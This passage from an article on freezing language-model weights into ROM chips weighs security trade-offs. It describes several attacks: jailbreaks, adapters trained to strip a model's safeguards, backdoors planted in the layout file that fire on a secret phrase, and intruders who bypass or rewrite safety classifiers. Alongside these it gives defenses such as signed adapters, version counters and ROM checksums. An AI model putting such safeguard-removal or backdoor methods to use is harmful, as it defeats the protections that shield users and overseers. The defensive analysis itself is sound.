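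### What the owner can still change

Developers often discover problems after release. Someone may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse, or the model may turn out to have a dangerous capability that nobody tested for. A developer with a weight file can retrain the model and replace the file on every server. With hardwired chips, the developer must re-spin the chip and replace every card to make the same correction, and the old weights stay in use until then.

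In the meantime, the operator can restrict or update the model's answers, although this doesn't remove anything from the ROM. A system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request, can tell the model to refuse certain topics, but a jailbreak may get round it. A filter, usually a separate program or model, can block requests and answers regardless of what the main model does. The operator can update both within minutes and supply new facts in the prompt, so a frozen model doesn't have to give outdated answers.

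An adapter can change the calculation inside a model even when the base weights are fixed in ROM. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* says that nobody can fine-tune a model once it is burned into a chip, but that applies only to the weights in the ROM. HC1 supports adapters, and so do several research designs. *ROMA* (2025) proposes a chip that stores a low-precision base model in ROM and more precise adapters in SRAM. *TOM* (2026) calls adapters a conceptually ideal partner for ROM and suggests shrinking them by limiting each weight to −1, 0 or 1.

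The rank of an adapter limits what it can change. Suppose a rank-1 adapter for a table with two inputs subtracts the second input from the first and adds twice the result to the first output:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs (3, 1), the difference is 2, so the adapter adds 4 to the first output. For (3, 3), the difference is 0, so it adds nothing. The adapter can correct only faults that depend on this difference. In a table with 4,096 inputs, a rank-16 adapter responds to only 16 such combinations, whereas retraining can change every weight separately.

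An adapter can still alter a model a good deal, as the one for Llama's noisy analog weights did. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses adapters to fit a fixed model to other tasks. Teaching a model a task is probably easier than removing an ability, because a user has to find only one request that the correction missed.

#### The same slot can remove safeguards

A thief can also use the adapter memory to remove a model's safeguards, because training an adapter to do this takes little compute. If the ROM holds a public model, the thief can train the adapter on any suitable computer and load it into the chip. Without a copy of the weights, they would have to try changes to the adapter and keep the ones that work, which is much slower, although a chip as fast as HC1 would help. Adapter memory that anyone can write to might also help a thief extract the weights, because it lets them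 control part of each layer's input.

The manufacturer can make the chip accept only adapters the developer has signed. The chip also needs a version counter that can't run backwards, or a thief could reload a signed adapter from before the developer fixed a problem. If the adapter contains a safety correction, the chip should refuse to run without an adapter. An attacker may be able to defeat all of these checks with fault injection, just as they might defeat an activation key check. The owner can't repair a flawed check if it is in the wiring.

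### What an owner gains from freezing a model

The main commercial reasons to hardwire a model are speed and energy. A hardwired chip avoids fetching weights from memory, which Li calculates takes about 2.24 joules per token for a 7-billion-weight model (14 gigabytes). Li puts the total energy for one multiplication at 4.05 picojoules on the hardwired chip and 201 picojoules on a graphics processor, which uses 160 of those to fetch the weight.

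But a data centre can fetch a weight once and use it for many customers. With 32 customers at a time, the 160 picojoules fall to 5 each, and the graphics processor's total drops to about 46. The hardwired chip would still use less than a tenth of that if Li's figures are right. Its advantage is much larger on a laptop or in a car, where each fetch serves only one user.

Some buyers also want a model that never changes. A hospital that has spent months testing a model may have to repeat the work when the developer retires it, whereas a chip in the hospital's own building keeps working. For uses such as medical diagnosis and analyzing legal documents, Li suggests choosing long-term-support versions, much as makers of embedded devices pick a stable version of Linux.

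To get those savings, an operator might build a mixed system that gives up the security. An analysis on xpu.pub lists such a system as an option for AMD, with graphics processors handling prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt. Prefill uses the same layers that later write the answer, so the graphics processors would need a copy of the main weights. The weight file that hardwiring removed would then be back on the server.

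#### Weights that an intruder can't alter

Besides stealing a model's weights, an intruder on an ordinary server can replace the weights file with an altered version, perhaps one that answers normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase and then ignores its safeguards. Checking the file's signature at start-up detects a replaced file, but not a change made in memory afterwards.

An intruder who controls the host can't change weights in mask ROM. This is hardwiring's strongest security property, and unlike the weights' secrecy, it doesn't weaken as microscopes improve. But the intruder can still change the system prompt, the input and output text, and any adapter or embedding table that the chip loads without checking. Analog arrays give less assurance because they contain circuits for rewriting their cells, even if the manufacturer has tried to disable those circuits.

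Permanence becomes a drawback if someone tampers with the weights before manufacture. An employee who alters the layout file puts the change into every chip made from it. If the change affects the model's answers only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, comparing the chip's answers to ordinary prompts with the original model's would probably miss it. A better check is to have the chip calculate a cryptographic checksum of its whole ROM. The developer can then compare this with a checksum of its own copy of the weights. A design without addressable memory, such as Liu's, would need a different test.

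### Four candidates

The value of secrecy, the expected life of the model and the risk of physical theft can favor different decisions about whether to freeze a model in silicon, as they do for these four models.

| Model | Value of secrecy | Expected life | Exposure to physical theft | Freeze it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in its first months | Very high | Short at the top, uncertain after that | Low in a guarded data centre | No |
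| Long-supported mid-sized model | Moderate | Two years or more | Low in a data centre, higher at customers' sites | Often |
| Safety classifier | Low in money, but a copy helps attackers | Short for new attacks, longer for basic rules | Same as the system it guards | Yes, with an updatable one beside it |
| Model in a device sold to the public | Must be low | As long as the device | Certain | Only if losing the weights is acceptable |

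#### A frontier model in its first months

Hardwiring would benefit this developer least, even though it has the most to lose from theft. To keep the model off ordinary servers, it would have to hold back a finished model for at least two months while competitors released theirs. If it launched on ordinary accelerators first, a thief could take the weights before the chips arrived. Large developers also run a model on several kinds of hardware, and hardwired chips would have to replace all of them to remove the weight files. Techzine reports that Claude Fable 5 runs on graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

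New models are also the most likely to need correcting. A dangerous ability found in the third month would be in every chip, and correcting it would require new masks, which would cost about $310 million for a trillion-weight model with Liu's design. TEEs, guarded buildings and limits on outgoing data protect a new model better because they work from the first day and allow updates.

#### A long-supported mid-sized model

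A model with about 20 billion weights would fit on one of Taalas's planned chips. If the developer promises to support the model for three years, the two-month delay hardly matters, since it leaves 34 months of use. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version of a 32-billion-weight model would cost $69 million, or about $2 million a month over those 34 months. That expense makes sense for a heavily used service but not for a small one.

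The difficult decision is when to freeze the model. Six months of public use would expose many of its faults, but the weights would spend those months on ordinary servers, and hardwiring the model afterwards would not protect against a copy stolen during that time. The developer can reduce this risk by running the model during those months only in its own guarded data centres, with trusted execution environments (TEEs) switched on.

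After that, the chips protect well against remote intruders, provided the developer also removes the model from its other servers and locks the master file away. They suit a guarded data centre much better than a customer's office, where a thief could walk out with a card.

#### A fixed safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that reads requests and answers and flags dangerous ones. It can be small; at HC1's density, a billion weights would take up about 100 mm². Few people would pay much for a stolen copy, but an attacker could use one to test different wordings in private until one gets past the classifier.

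Integrity matters more here than secrecy. An intruder who can edit an ordinary classifier can make it approve everything, and the operator might not notice for weeks. The intruder can't edit a hardwired classifier, so it keeps working as designed. But its blind spots are also permanent, so attackers who find a wording that gets past it can share that wording and keep using it for as long as the chip is in use.

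Running two classifiers solves much of this. A hardwired one enforces rules that rarely change, an updatable one handles new attacks, and a request goes through only if both accept it. However, two classifiers raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they could block nearly 2%.

The hardwired classifier has to be placed where nobody can bypass it. If it is on a separate card, an intruder who controls the host can stop sending text to it. If it is on the same chip as the main model and every answer has to pass through it, neither an intruder nor someone who steals the card can bypass it.

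#### A model in a device sold to the public

Anyone can buy this chip in a shop, along with as many spares as they need to practice the readout and correct errors. The owner should assume that a well-funded competitor or a state can obtain the weights. Hardwiring may still deter small-scale copying, but it can't protect a model worth far more than the cost of a readout.

In other respects these devices suit hardwiring well. The energy saving is large because there is only one user, and ETN considers mass-market and industrial products with a narrow, stable task the best use for frozen models. Li's costs also look attractive, though the mask costs need correcting. Li adds $250 to the price of each device for masks, which spreads one mask set of about $2.5 million over 10,000 devices. That figure is right for TinyLlama, which uses a single chip. The 7-billion-weight version has eight chips,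 each holding different layers of the model, so a full mask set for each chip would add $2,000 per device, or $20 if a million devices were made.

The sensible choice is therefore a public model with a private, encrypted adapter. The model should also be safe enough that the manufacturer would be willing to leave it in strangers' hands without any safeguards. The manufacturer can send out new filters and adapters, but some owners won't install them and others will remove them. Replacing the chips would mean recalling every device, and the manufacturer would never get some of them back.
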